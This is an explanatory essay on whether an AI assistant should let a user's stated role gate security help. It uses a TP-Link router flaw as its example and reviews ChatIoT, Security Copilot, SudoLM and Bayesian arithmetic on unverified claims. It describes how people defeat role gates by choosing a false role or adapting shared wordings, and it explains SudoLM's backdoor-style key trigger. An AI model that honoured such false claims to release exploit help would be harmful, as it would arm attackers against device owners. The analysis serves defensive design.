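# Should a user's stated role change what security information an AI assistant gives?

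## Background: security information, user roles and where a gate can sit

AI assistants answer computer security questions from anyone. Home users ask about their routers, analysts ask about attacks on their employers, and criminals ask about other people's machines, often in the same words. An assistant can take account of who is asking in several ways, and the companies that build and run assistants have to decide how much a user's role should change the information the assistant gives.

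A user might ask what is wrong with the TP-Link TL-WR841N, a small home router, and what to do about it. Zero Day Initiative's *TP-Link TL-WR841N dropbearpwd Improper Authentication Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023) made the router's flaw public. The router's built-in web server does not properly check who is connecting, so an attacker on the same or an adjacent network can read passwords stored on the device without logging in. On September 3, 2025, CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of those used in real attacks, according to MITRE's catalogue record of the same title (2024).

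The right answer for a consumer is short. TP-Link's *Security Advisory for CVE-2023-50224* (2026) treats the model as partly patched, with new firmware for hardware version 11, a European build for version 12, and nothing for versions 8 to 10. No affected model updates itself. TP-Link advises customers to buy a supported router or, failing that, to install the latest firmware by hand and switch off remote management. Beyond this, the consumer mostly needs to know where to find the hardware version number.

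An analyst at a firm whose staff work from home needs to know who is using the flaw and what an attack looks like. The FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026) reports that Russian military intelligence has been breaking into routers since at least 2024, some of them through this flaw. The attackers change the routers' settings so that every laptop and phone connected to them looks up internet addresses through servers the attackers control. The analyst can act on this, for instance by checking which lookup servers the home routers use.

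A developer who writes firmware for a similar router wants to know what caused the mistake and how to test whether her own product shares it. The most convincing test is to carry out the attack on her own bench. A trainer may want to demonstrate the attack to a class, on a router bought for the purpose. A fifth person, who wants to get into a neighbour's router, can ask the developer's question word for word.

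### From advisory to attack

The flaw in the router is a vulnerability. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates between the people who find flaws and the makers who fix them, defines a vulnerability in *Vulnerability* as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. Put simply, it is a feature, probably unintended, that lets an attacker do something they otherwise could not. Many vulnerabilities come from coding errors, and others come from design decisions, bad settings and unexpected interactions between systems.

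A publicly known vulnerability usually has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The router's flaw is CVE-2023-50224. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that an authorised body, such as a software vendor or a research group, assigns the number, and MITRE, a non-profit organisation, publishes the record.

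An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* says that some exploits only demonstrate that the vulnerability exists, while others help an adversary attack. An exploit that only demonstrates the vulnerability is a proof of concept. CISA notes that researchers and vendors regularly exchange proofs of concept because the code helps the vendor develop a patch, but publishing the same code can make attacks more likely.

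A request for such code is therefore dual-use, meaning that the answer is useful to both defenders and attackers. Much less dangerous requests are dual-use too. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking an assistant to scan a private codebase for common kinds of vulnerability, which the owner might do as a routine check or an intruder might do as the first step of an attack.

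Security information varies considerably in how much work it leaves for an attacker, and four levels are enough to classify it for most purposes.

| Level | What the user gets | In the router's case |
|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | That the flaw exists, which products have it, and the remedy | The affected models, the fixed firmware, the advice to replace the device |
| Explanation of the flaw | The cause, the way attackers use it, the traces they leave | Why the web server gives up passwords, and what attackers do with them |
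| Working exploit | Code or exact steps that make use of the flaw | A script that extracts the password from a TL-WR841N |
| Live attack | The exploit running against a system without its owner's permission | Finding such routers online and running the script against them |

A request can move up these levels one added sentence at a time. Linder and colleagues start with the codebase scan, then add an instruction to write an exploit for whatever the scan finds, and then another to find targets with Shodan (a search engine for internet-connected devices) and run the exploit against them.

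Security professionals made a similar distinction long before there were AI assistants. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a practice of limited disclosure, in which the finder announces a flaw but withholds the proof of concept or other technical details to slow attackers down while a fix goes out. Other finders prefer full disclosure and publish everything, including code. NIST, the US standards agency, has two definitions of *technical vulnerability information*, one covering just the flaw and the other a detailed description that includes the steps or code needed to exploit it.

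The boundary between explanation and exploit is the least reliable of the three. In the router case, the two differ somewhat. NCSC's *APT28 exploit routers to enable DNS hijacking operations* (2026), from Britain's cybersecurity agency, describes the attackers sending one specially crafted web request to obtain the password and a second to change the router's settings. That description is an explanation, while the text of the two requests would be an exploit. But if the flaw were a password that the manufacturer had fixed in the firmware, anyone who learned the password could get in. CERT/CC's *Exploitation*, which grades vulnerabilities by whether attackers are using them, gives a flaw with a well-known method of exploitation the same grade as one with public exploit code, and notes that exploiting a fixed password may require no tools.

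A training demonstration and an attack may use the same exploit code, but the attack lacks the system owner's consent. CISA counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's consent, and it excludes security research and proofs of concept. Whether the owner consented is a fact outside the conversation, which is much of the reason people consider asking users who they are.

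### Roles and what stands behind them

An assistant that knows a user's role can use it to tailor its answers or to gate them. Tailoring means changing the wording, depth or emphasis of an answer to suit the user, without withholding anything on safety grounds. Gating means giving or withholding information or help according to who is asking. A follow-up question usually shows which the assistant has done. For example, the consumer's answer about the router leaves out the network port on which the web server listens, because she has no use for it. If she then asks for the port, an assistant that was tailoring will give it to her, while one that was gating will decline because she is only a consumer. Tailoring on a guess about the user's role is easier to defend than gating on one, because a user who gets a poorly tailored answer only has to ask a second question.

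How much guesswork a role involves depends on who vouches for it. A declared role is one the user states or picks from a menu, without proof. Declared roles are enough for ChatIoT, a research assistant for connected devices designed to choose documents and tailor answers to the type of user (Dong, Aung and colleagues, *ChatIoT*).

A deployer-vouched role comes from the deployer, the business that runs the assistant, often using a model from another company, the provider. A bank might write in the assistant's standing instructions (the system prompt) that every user belongs to its security team, or it might have the assistant read each person's job from the staff login. The login is better evidence, because the bank may have written the instructions without controlling who can reach the assistant. A role chosen from a drop-down menu on the bank's public website is still only a declared role,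 because the bank wrote the options but doesn't know who is choosing them.

A verified role is a role or identity that the provider has checked against outside evidence before granting access. How useful the check is depends on what it covers. A passport, for example, shows a person's name and nationality, but not whether he works in security or owns the router in question.

Digital identity systems make roughly the same distinctions. NIST's *Glossary* defines a "claimed identity" as a person's declaration of unvalidated and unverified attributes, which is close to a declared role. An "assertion" is a statement about a user, possibly including the user's attributes, that an identity provider passes to another service. A deployer's staff login can work in much this way. "Identity proofing" means collecting and checking evidence that links a claimed identity to a real person.

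Ordinary computer systems separate authentication from authorisation, which chat interfaces tend to conflate. Authentication concerns who the user is. The user proves control of a password, key or other authenticator that belongs to an account. Strictly, this shows only that the right account holder has returned, and tying the account to a real person requires identity proofing. Authorisation concerns what the user may access, which software typically decides from what it knows about them. An employee may therefore log in successfully and still be refused access to payroll records.

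Role-based access control is the standard way to make the second decision in large organisations. NIST traces its formal version to David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn in 1992, and says an organisation applies it by identifying the operations a job requires, attaching those privileges to a role, and assigning employees to the proper roles. A hospital's "ward nurse" role might permit reading charts and recording doses but not changing a prescription. When a nurse moves to another department, an administrator changes her role and the permissions follow. Users control neither the permissions nor the assignments, because administrators attach permissions to roles and make users members of them (Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn, 1995). Some systems let a user choose which role to work in, but only from those an administrator has given her.

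An assistant that accepts "I'm a security analyst" has no administrator to assign or confirm that role. The hospital's system controls access to charts and prescriptions, which exist before anyone asks for them and have their own permissions, but an assistant composes its answer on request, so nothing has already labeled that answer a "working exploit". Even when the role is verified, a person or system still has to decide which level of information the request calls for.

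### The path of a request

Suppose a user signs in, writes that he does penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before others do), and asks for a working exploit for CVE-2023-50224. Designs vary, but systems commonly have four places between the request and the answer where a user's role can affect the result.

An account's permissions apply before the user types anything. The provider or deployer has a record of what the account may do, and that record can determine which model answers, which tools it can use and which blocks are in force. Typing a sentence about penetration testing does not change the record. Provider access programmes, which give some accounts more security help after a check, operate at this stage.

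The user's role can next affect the choice of documents, in assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation. These assistants fetch documents and then use them to answer. An assistant might fetch TP-Link's advisory for a consumer, and add a database of exploits for an analyst. This is mostly tailoring, though it can become gating when some users are denied access to a collection. Gating works well for private documents, such as a company's list of unpatched machines. It works less well for public knowledge, because the model may have learned the same material in training and be able to answer without the document.

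The model's own judgment can also serve as a gate. Developers train models to help with some requests and refuse others. The model reads the user's stated role as part of the same text as the request, and a false claim can be worded exactly like a true one. To judge the claim, the model can use the deployer's standing instructions, the rest of the conversation, and whether the request fits the job the user claims to do. For example, a real penetration tester might be expected to know which systems the client has agreed to have tested.

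Finally, many assistants have a classifier, a separate automatic system that screens requests or answers and can block them independently of the main model. It can act before the model starts writing, after it starts, or both. Its designers can make it ignore everything users say about themselves or apply looser settings to accounts with certain permissions.

A request for an exploit has to pass each of these gates in turn. The classifier can still block a user whose explanation gets the request past the model. The two refusals may look the same to the user, who may keep explaining to a system where explanations have no effect. A stated role can therefore change the outcome only if it affects the gate that is blocking the request, which may not be the gate where the user stated it.

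Each of these gates can err by helping an attacker or by refusing or blocking a defender's legitimate request, which is called a false refusal. With the same information, a gate can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A gate that allows every request for exploit code lets the developer test her patch but also gives the burglar his script, and a gate that blocks every request stops them both. To reduce both errors, the gate needs more information that distinguishes the developer from the burglar. A role might provide it, if the burglar cannot claim that role as easily as the developer can.

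The harm each error does also depends on the level of information. If an assistant refuses to tell a consumer that her router is on CISA's list, she may leave it plugged in with its passwords exposed, and the refusal keeps nothing from an attacker, who can read the same thing on TP-Link's website. Few consumers will ever need a working script, but the people who write the patches do, and so do the people who would run it against a stranger's router.

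## Choosing what to retrieve from a declared role

A declared role can affect an answer by changing which documents the assistant retrieves before writing it, as in ChatIoT, the research assistant for connected devices. Dong and colleagues built ChatIoT because raw vulnerability databases are hard for most people to read, and even experienced analysts struggle to get anything useful out of them. They wanted more relevant answers and lower computing costs, and did not present the design as a safety measure. But ChatIoT can leave out its collection of exploits, so the user's role may affect how close the answer comes to a working attack.

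### From a role to an answer

ChatIoT has five roles: consumer, security analyst, technical officer, developer and trainer. Each has a prewritten background text that describes the user's knowledge, goals and requirements for an answer. The consumer's text specifies practical steps a general user can follow. The analyst's text describes an expert who requires "detailed information about the vulnerabilities, exploits, and technical configurations of IoT devices" (internet of things devices, such as routers, cameras and smart locks). The technical officer manages patches and compliance inside an organisation, the developer designs products, and the trainer needs case studies and simplified explanations.

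The assistant can draw on five collections of documents, each searched by its own retriever. The first two hold vulnerabilities and exploits from VARIoT, a database of security problems in connected devices. The third holds attackers' tactics and techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue for industrial control systems. The fourth contains 17 public threat reports, and the fifth contains records from cybersecurity labelling schemes such as Singapore's, which give products a security level from 1 to 4.

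In the notation below, M is the language model, Q is the user's question, R₁ to R₅ are the retrievers, and "role" includes the background text. ChatIoT then works in three steps:

1. **Select.** (S₁, …, S₅) = M(task, role, Q, descriptions of R₁ to R₅). Each S is either true or false.
2. **Retrieve.** For each i from 1 to 5, Dᵢ = Rᵢ(Q) if Sᵢ is true. Otherwise Dᵢ is empty.
3. **Answer.** A = M(task, role, Q, D₁, …, D₅).

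The role appears in the first and third steps but not the second. If the selector turns on the same retrievers for a consumer and an analyst who ask the same question, the algorithm runs the same searches for both. Their answers can still differ because the model reads the role again when it writes them.

The second step narrows the search by product. A language model turns the question into a search phrase and a filter on the documents' metadata, labels such as a product name or record number. For example, when an analyst asked about security issues with a D-Link DCS-942 camera, the filter for the vulnerability collection kept only records whose product field contained that camera's name. The filter for the labelling collection required both the manufacturer and the model to match. The threat reports have no such filter because they are mostly unstructured text.

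Suppose the consumer with the TL-WR841N asks ChatIoT whether her router is safe. The selector might turn on the vulnerability and labelling collections. Their retrievers would search for records about that router, and the answer prompt would include an instruction to keep the advice simple. If she had chosen "security analyst", the selector might also have turned on the exploit collection, and the answer prompt would have described her as an expert who needs exploit details.

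### What the selector chose

Dong and colleagues publish one set of choices for each role, which a small model, LLaMA3:8B, generated for an example question.

| Role | Example question | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | S₄ | S₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Is it secure to use Signify Smart Lighting at home? | On | Off | On | Off | On |
| Security analyst | Conduct a security assessment for a TP-Link AX6000 router | On | On | On | Off | Off |
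| Technical officer | Check attack techniques and security labelling for the company's TP-Link routers | On | On | Off | On | On |
| Developer | Develop a security roadmap for the next generation of Wi-Fi routers | On | Off | On | Off | On |
| Trainer | Explain the importance of cybersecurity labelling for smart locks | On | Off | Off | Off | On |

The original only numbers the columns, but S₂ is the exploit collection, since the system diagram and the list of data sources both put exploits after vulnerabilities. S₅ is almost certainly the labelling collection, which comes last in the list and was on for both questions about labels. S₃ and S₄ are less clear. The list puts attack techniques third and threat reports fourth, but for the technical officer's question about attack techniques, the selector turned on S₄ and left S₃ off. Either the columns follow a different order from the list, or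 the selector left out the collection needed for the question.

The S₂ column includes exploits only for the analyst and the technical officer, but this is weak evidence of an access policy because each role has a different question. A trainer who wants to explain product labels has no use for exploits, and an analyst who asked the same question might not get them either.

In an earlier version of the paper, Dong and colleagues show the same pattern of choices beside longer questions. The analyst's question there asks for an assessment "including vulnerability, exploits, and threats", so a selector that did not use the role could have turned on the exploit collection based on the question alone.

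The camera example also suggests that the selector's choice depends a lot on the question. The selector chose the labelling collection for the analyst who asked about the D-Link camera, but apparently not for the analyst in the table, who asked about a TP-Link router. Dong and colleagues don't report a test that isolates the effect of the role. Such a test would need to give the selector the same question under all five roles, several times each, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input.

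Turning on S₂ could matter a good deal for safety, because the model may then receive actual exploit material and not just a notice that an exploit exists. When Dong and colleagues prepared the exploit collection, they asked three language models which parts of each record to make searchable as text. All three included the field that holds the exploit itself, along with the title and description.

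The only full analyst's answer in the paper doesn't go that far. It responds to a request to investigate vulnerabilities and exploits in TP-Link routers by listing types of flaw, affected models, risk ratings and remedies. Its section on exploits names several, including one that resets an administrator's password, but gives no code or exact steps. On the scale from public advisory to live attack, the answer is at most an explanation of the flaw.

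### How well it worked, and for whom

Dong and colleagues tested ChatIoT on 50 synthetic questions, ten for each role, and compared its answers with those the same underlying language model gave without the document collections. A separate model, LLaMA3:70B, scored both answers from 0 to 5 for reliability, relevance, technical quality and friendliness. The reliability scores for the three most capable underlying models were as follows, with ChatIoT's score first and the score without the document collections second.

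| Role | LLaMA3.1:70B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 4.40 / 3.70 | 4.55 / 4.00 | 4.90 / 3.92 |
| Security analyst | 4.70 / 4.05 | 4.80 / 3.51 | 4.80 / 4.08 |
| Technical officer | 4.45 / 4.08 | 4.85 / 4.24 | 5.00 / 3.90 |
| Developer | 4.35 / 4.49 | 4.75 / 3.82 | 4.95 / 3.92 |
| Trainer | 4.30 / 4.61 | 4.40 / 4.23 | 4.50 / 4.20 |

With GPT-4o, the analyst gained most, going from 3.51 to 4.80. But with LLaMA3.1:70B the consumer gained slightly more than the analyst in reliability, and with DeepSeek-R1 the technical officer gained most. The trainer did worse with ChatIoT on all four measures when it ran on LLaMA3.1:70B, and the largest drop was in friendliness, from 4.65 to 4.25. Dong and colleagues think this is because the collections contain plenty about flaws and attacks but little training material.

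These gains may be overstated. The scoring model received both answers together, labelled "ChatIoT_answer" and "LLM-A_answer", and the published prompt puts ChatIoT's first. A bias toward the first answer, or toward the one with a product's name on it, would have raised ChatIoT's scores. Hiding the labels and swapping the order would have been an easy way to check for this.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because ChatIoT both retrieves documents and uses the user's role. Most of the analyst's gain could come simply from having access to vulnerability records, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the role. A fairer test would give both systems the same document collections and tell only one of them the user's role.

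Dong and colleagues compare ChatIoT with ordinary retrieval on one question, in which a consumer asks for a Wi-Fi router with a security label of level 1 or higher. Ordinary retrieval searched every collection and began its answer with technical flaws in D-Link and Tenda routers, including the names of the vulnerable pages, before it recommended any products. ChatIoT searched only the labelling records and went straight to the recommendations. This is a better answer, but the question would justify it even without the stated role, because an analyst shopping for a router wouldn't need a list of buffer overflows either.

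Dong and colleagues' human survey was small, with 13 participants for each role, and graduate students and junior researchers stood in for security analysts. In the earlier version of the paper, they describe showing evaluators four questions per role, each with an answer from ChatIoT and one from GPT-4o alone, and asking which was more suitable. Evaluators preferred ChatIoT for every role, most strongly for the analyst and least for the technical officer. Like the automatic scores, the survey is limited because it compares a system that has documents with one that doesn't.

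None of these evaluations covers misuse, refusals or false roles. They didn't test whether someone could get exploit details by posing as an analyst, or whether a consumer could get them by asking a second time. The four measures wouldn't have detected the problem anyway, because an accurate, relevant and technically excellent account of an exploit would raise ChatIoT's scores even if the user were a burglar who had chosen "security analyst". This is a reasonable omission in a prototype that aims to be helpful. The Singapore University of Technology and Design, where Dong and colleagues developed ChatIoT, offers it to partners at technology readiness level 4–5, which means roughly that it has worked in trials but isn't a finished product.

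### Tailoring that can act as a gate

ChatIoT is designed to use roles to tailor its answers. Its selector prompt asks the model to pick appropriate retrievers for the user and the question, and as printed it contains no rule about who may see what. However, a user whose role turns off the exploit collection may get less information than one whose role turns it on. In that case the tailoring effectively restricts access, though it would do little to stop an attacker.

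The simplest way for an attacker to get past role-based retrieval is to pick another role. Dong and colleagues describe no check on the choice, and choosing "security analyst" helps him more than typing the same claim into an ordinary chat. ChatIoT expands the label into its background text, so both prompts describe him as an expert who requires detailed information about exploits. The model reads this description, which the designers wrote, as part of its instructions. The role is still unverified, but it reaches the model in much the same form as one the deployer has vouched for.

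An attacker may not need to change his role, because the selector is a language model that takes the role and the question together as input. If a consumer asks for exploits by name, the selector may well choose the exploit collection because it is relevant to the question. That is appropriate for tailoring, since a consumer with an unusual question deserves an answer. But it would be a poor way to enforce a permission, which should depend on a fixed rule and not on how a model weighs the role against the question.

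Even if the selector always withheld exploits from consumers, the information would still be easy to find because the collections come from public sources. Some of these sources require a key for automated access and return only a few records at a time. Those limits inconvenience a researcher building a database but would hardly hinder someone who wants one exploit for one router.

The model also keeps whatever it learned in training. When Dong and colleagues put their TP-Link question to GPT-4o without any documents, it listed eight kinds of weakness and gave CVE numbers for six specific flaws. ChatIoT's answer to the same question had no CVE numbers, although Dong and colleagues credit it with citing them. Even if some of GPT-4o's details were wrong, its answer shows that turning off a retriever does not stop the model from discussing exploits.

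An accidental restriction like this is more likely to inconvenience honest users. A developer who has just written a patch may need an exploit to test it, but the background text for her role mentions vulnerabilities and design practices, so the selector may leave exploits out. She would notice a refusal, but this answer looks complete, so she has no reason to ask for more. An assistant could avoid this by listing the collections it searched and letting the user add others. This would give users no information they couldn't already get by stating a different role.

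A later assistant makes the user's identity part of the model's reasoning. *Large Language Model-driven Security Assistant for Internet of Things via Chain-of-Thought* (Zeng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes ICoT, a method that uses chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. In ICoT, the model can consider who is asking and what the flaw is during those steps. In principle, this could tailor answers better than a single instruction to "answer for a consumer", because the model has to work out what the flaw means for this kind of user before it decides what to tell them.

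An assistant of this kind could also let users write their own role descriptions. That would help someone whose job doesn't fit a short menu, such as a hospital technician who maintains connected infusion pumps, but it would give up the small amount of control that ChatIoT's designers kept by writing each role's description themselves. An identity doesn't become more likely to be true because the model reasons about it at greater length, and a false description would give the model a more detailed false premise than a false menu choice would.

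### Retrieval tied to a login

A company can enforce access limits on retrieval without relying on the language model. The assistant identifies the user from the staff login, and each data source checks that person's permissions before it returns anything. In the notation used for ChatIoT, the assistant would search collection i only if both Sᵢ and Pᵢ(u) are true, where Sᵢ records whether the model selected the collection as relevant and Pᵢ(u) records whether user u has permission to read it. The model can then search only collections the user is allowed to read, and nothing the user types changes those permissions.

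Microsoft describes one such product, Security Copilot, an assistant for organisations' security teams. It requests data as the signed-in user, which Microsoft calls on-behalf-of authentication, so it cannot go beyond the access the user already has. The product also has its own owner and contributor roles. These control what someone can do on the platform, such as starting a session or changing settings, but do not by themselves give access to security data.

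In Microsoft's example, an analyst with the contributor role can open Security Copilot and ask questions, but she also needs a role such as Microsoft Sentinel Reader to see incidents from Microsoft Sentinel, the company's security monitoring service. To see device and policy data from Intune, the device management service, she needs an Intune role too. An administrator assigns these roles, just as a hospital administrator assigns the role of ward nurse.

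People also decide which plugins (connectors to data sources and other services) the assistant can use. *Manage plugins in Microsoft Security Copilot* says that, by default, only owners can add and manage their own custom plugins, and that owners decide who may add plugins for the whole organisation. ChatIoT's selector also chooses sources, but it does so for each question, by relevance, whereas an owner's setting applies whatever the question.

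Permissions on a document do not automatically carry over to text that an assistant writes from it. Security Copilot lets a user share a session with colleagues who have access to the platform, but Microsoft warns that the data check is not repeated when they open it. Someone without Intune access can therefore read a full answer based on Intune data. Shared sessions are read-only, and forwarding the link to a third person doesn't give that person access. An organisation that relies on retrieval permissions still has to consider where the answers go afterwards.

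Like other limits on document access, role-based retrieval restricts access to private records better than access to public knowledge about exploits. Security Copilot's website plugins, for example, fetch content anonymously, so the user's permissions don't apply. The platform roles control sessions, files, plugins and settings, but not how much help a user may get with an exploit.

Some organisations restrict access to the whole assistant. *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (Booth, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal assistant at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence that searches the centre's published guidance. Only trusted users on the internal network can reach it. Each page in its index has a file name, a web address and a page number, but the paper describes no permissions for individual documents, so everyone with access can search everything. This makes sense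 because the guidance is already public, and the restriction is there only to protect the system from attacks and unauthorised access.

The same chatbot shows a partial way to keep a model from answering with information from its training data. Booth and colleagues prompt the model to answer only from the passages it has retrieved, then use it again to check whether those passages support the answer. Users don't see answers that fail the check. The check is meant to catch invented answers, but a similar one could make document permissions more effective, since an exploit the model learned in training would have no retrieved passage to support it. Booth and colleagues warn that unsupported answers can still get through, and an assistant confined to its documents is less useful whenever they don't cover the question.

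### A model that needs a key

Researchers have also tried to put the access rule inside the model. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that safety training treats everyone alike, so a licensed doctor who asks about prescription drugs can get the same refusal as anyone else. They considered training a separate model for each group of users, but this would be expensive to build and maintain. They also considered a filter outside the model, but a general model may mix public and restricted knowledge in one answer, and blocking every such answer would mean refusing many questions that could have been answered with public knowledge alone.

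Their solution is a secret key. They divide the model's knowledge into a public part and a privileged part. The key is a string of ten random tokens (the word fragments a model reads), so it is very hard to guess. An authorised user puts it in the system prompt, and the model can then answer from both parts. Without the key, the model answers public questions normally and refuses privileged ones.

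The model learns this from pairs of answers. For a privileged question with the key, the training data mark the detailed answer as better and the refusal as worse. For the same question without the key, the preference is reversed. Liu and colleagues train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that minimises the following loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β log [f(y₊ | x) / f₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [f(y₋ | x) / f₀(y₋ | x)] )

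Here x is the input, including the key if there is one, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. f is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and f₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls as the ratio f/f₀ for the preferred answer increases relative to the same ratio for the rejected one. With enough examples, the model comes to associate the key with detailed answers to privileged questions.

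This is the same mechanism as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently, and Liu and colleagues describe it that way. They used it to control access to medical knowledge in general and, in a second setting, to specific knowledge that the model's owner wants to protect. For the medical setting, they used about 7,320 exchanges from an online forum where patients ask doctors questions. They kept a fifth of the data for testing and had GPT-4 write 1,000 non-medical questions to check that the model still answered those. They report that the key controlled access effectively in both settings while the model kept its general abilities.

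SudoLM goes further than ChatIoT because it can restrict access to what the model learned in training, which turning off a retriever can't do. A user can't get the key just by saying he is a doctor, but having the key doesn't prove that he is one. If an authorised doctor posts it online, anyone who copies it can use it. Replacing it would probably mean retraining the model, because the model learned that particular string in training. If doctors share a key, the owner also can't withdraw access from just one of them.

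The builders of a security version would also have to decide what counts as privileged. Medical questions are fairly easy to separate from the rest, but an explanation of a router flaw can become an exploit within a few sentences, and someone would have to label thousands of examples as privileged or not. The leaks are easier to deal with. A company could keep the key on its own server and add it to the prompt only after a staff login, so that users never see it. The login and its permissions would then determine who gets the restricted answers, and the key would only signal to the model that the user has access.

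## How much an unverified role statement should count

Without a login or a key, an assistant has only the user's word for who they are. That word is still evidence, and its value depends on how often attackers say the same thing. Whether it should change the answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### The decision as arithmetic

Let p be the probability that the person asking is an attacker. Let B be the benefit of the answer to a legitimate user and H the expected harm of giving the same answer to an attacker. Refusing produces neither, so it counts as zero. Answering is better than refusing when

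(1 − p) × B > p × H

which is the same as

p / (1 − p) < B / H

The left side is the odds that the asker is an attacker. If H is 500 times B, the assistant should answer as long as there is less than one attacker per 500 legitimate users.

B and H both measure what the assistant adds to what the person could get elsewhere. Both are small for the TP-Link advisory, which is already public, but H is so close to zero that the assistant should answer even if it suspects the user is an attacker. With a working exploit, B might be the days a developer saves in testing her patch. H is the increase in the chance of a successful attack, multiplied by the damage it would do. Linder and colleagues also use that increase and that damage to estimate how useful an answer is to attackers.

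H is much harder to estimate than B. Linder and colleagues point out that a small share of attacks causes most of the harm, so the average depends on rare disasters that an assistant can hardly foresee from one question. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which considerations matter than for calculating an answer.

Each level of information also has its own B and H. An assistant that should refuse to write an exploit may still be right to explain the flaw, so when a request fails the test at one level, the assistant has reason to try the level below.

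A role statement changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of attackers who make the statement ÷ share of legitimate users who make it)

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a role statement makes an attack less likely only if a larger share of legitimate users than of attackers make it. Whether the statement sounds professional is irrelevant, as is the fact that most people who make it are telling the truth.

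### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people ask an assistant for a working exploit and 1,000 of them are attackers. The odds that any one of them is an attacker are 1 to 999. Suppose also that 90% of the attackers claim a professional role, because they expect to need one, but only 30% of the legitimate users do. The odds that someone who claims a role is an attacker are then 1 to 333, three times as high.

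Suppose the assistant could use an outside check that 1% of attackers and 60% of legitimate users pass. Passing divides the odds by 60, which brings them to about 1 to 60,000. The table shows the rule's recommendation for each group when H is 500 times B and when it is 5,000 times B.

| Group | Attackers | Legitimate users | Odds | H = 500 B | H = 5,000 B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, ignoring claims | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1 to 999 | Answer | Refuse |
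| Users who claim a role | 900 | 299,700 | 1 to 333 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Users who claim no role | 100 | 699,300 | About 1 to 7,000 | Answer | Answer |
| Users who pass the check | 10 | 599,400 | About 1 to 60,000 | Answer | Answer |
| Users who don't pass it | 990 | 399,600 | About 1 to 404 | Refuse | Refuse |

At H = 500 B, the assistant answers a user who says nothing about himself but refuses him if he says he is a penetration tester, even though 99.7% of the people who claim a role are honest. The remaining 0.3% is three times the share of attackers in the whole group, which is enough to cross the limit.

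At H = 500 B, the check also makes the rule refuse 399,600 legitimate users whom the assistant would otherwise answer, because not passing makes them look more suspicious. The check is still worthwhile overall because it stops 990 of the 1,000 attackers. In practice, many honest people would never hear of the check or would not want to hand over their documents, and the more of them there are, the weaker a missing verification is as evidence against a user.

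When the stakes rise to H = 5,000 B, an assistant that ignores role claims should refuse everyone. An assistant that considers them should refuse people who only claim a role and answer people who pass the check. On these figures, it should also answer people who say nothing about their role, because only 10% of attackers stay silent, compared with 70% of legitimate users.

But that result would not last, because attackers who discover that claiming a role gets them refused will stop claiming one. If all 1,000 stay silent, the silent group has one attacker for every 699 legitimate users. At H = 5,000 B, the assistant should then refuse that group too and answer only verified users.

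At the lower stakes, refusing everyone who claims a role is eventually worse than ignoring the claims. Answering everyone is worth 499,000 B (999,000 B in benefits minus 500,000 B in harm). Refusing everyone who claims a role raises this to 649,300 B at first. Once attackers stop claiming roles, the total falls to 199,300 B, because the assistant then answers every attacker and refuses 299,700 honest professionals for mentioning their jobs.

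### What happens to a claim that earns a reward

If an assistant reliably gives exploit code to anyone who says "I'm a penetration tester," every attacker who knows this will say it, since saying it takes no effort. Once all attackers make the claim, legitimate users can't make it at a higher rate, so it no longer lowers the odds that a user is an attacker. At best, all legitimate users make the claim too, and the odds stay the same.

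Economists who study signalling, or how people convey what others can't observe, use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no effort to make and can't be checked. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A consumer who tells an assistant that she is a beginner wants an answer she can follow, so lying would only hurt her. This is why declared roles work well enough for tailoring. With gating, the attacker wants the assistant to believe something false, and such statements stop being informative once he knows which one works.

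Some attackers won't adapt, because they are careless or don't know that the assistant takes roles into account, so a role claim may keep some value for a while. But people share wordings that work, and an assistant used by millions gives attackers a shared target to practise on.

Evidence of a user's role stays informative if producing it takes honest users less effort or money than the answer is worth to them, and takes attackers more than the answer is worth to them. Penetration testers, for example, usually already have a written agreement with the client about which systems they may test, so they can produce it in a minute, whereas an attacker has to forge one. This only helps if someone checks the document, because a forged letter that nobody checks is almost as easy to produce as a one-sentence claim.

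Accountability can make a role statement more credible, because a user who lies may face consequences later. A user who lies under his own name, on an account his employer pays for, risks losing the account and perhaps his job, while one who lies from a free account opened that morning risks nothing. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) observe in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that authorisation in real security work is explicit, tied to roles and open to audit. Authorisation claimed in a chat message is usually explicit, but neither tied to a role nor open to audit.

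The rest of the conversation can also support or undermine a claimed role, depending on whether the requests fit the job. For example, Linder and colleagues' experts considered a request to collect files with password-like names from a company's cloud storage and then erase the activity logs, and judged it atypical of routine defensive work. A claim to be an auditor does little to explain why the user wants the logs erased.

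Someone who knows the trade can easily fake consistency, so checking for it mostly catches lazy liars. An assistant also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. "I'm a security analyst" and "I have permission to test this" are often part of the same prepared opening. If each statement alone triples the odds that the user is legitimate, the two together may still only triple them, because an attacker who writes one will usually write the other.

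### Reasons to let claims count

Most people who ask security questions have legitimate reasons, and an assistant that disbelieves every stated role treats all of them as suspects because of a few. It also ignores information that would improve its answers. If a developer says she has just patched a router's web server, for example, the assistant can work out which test would help her.

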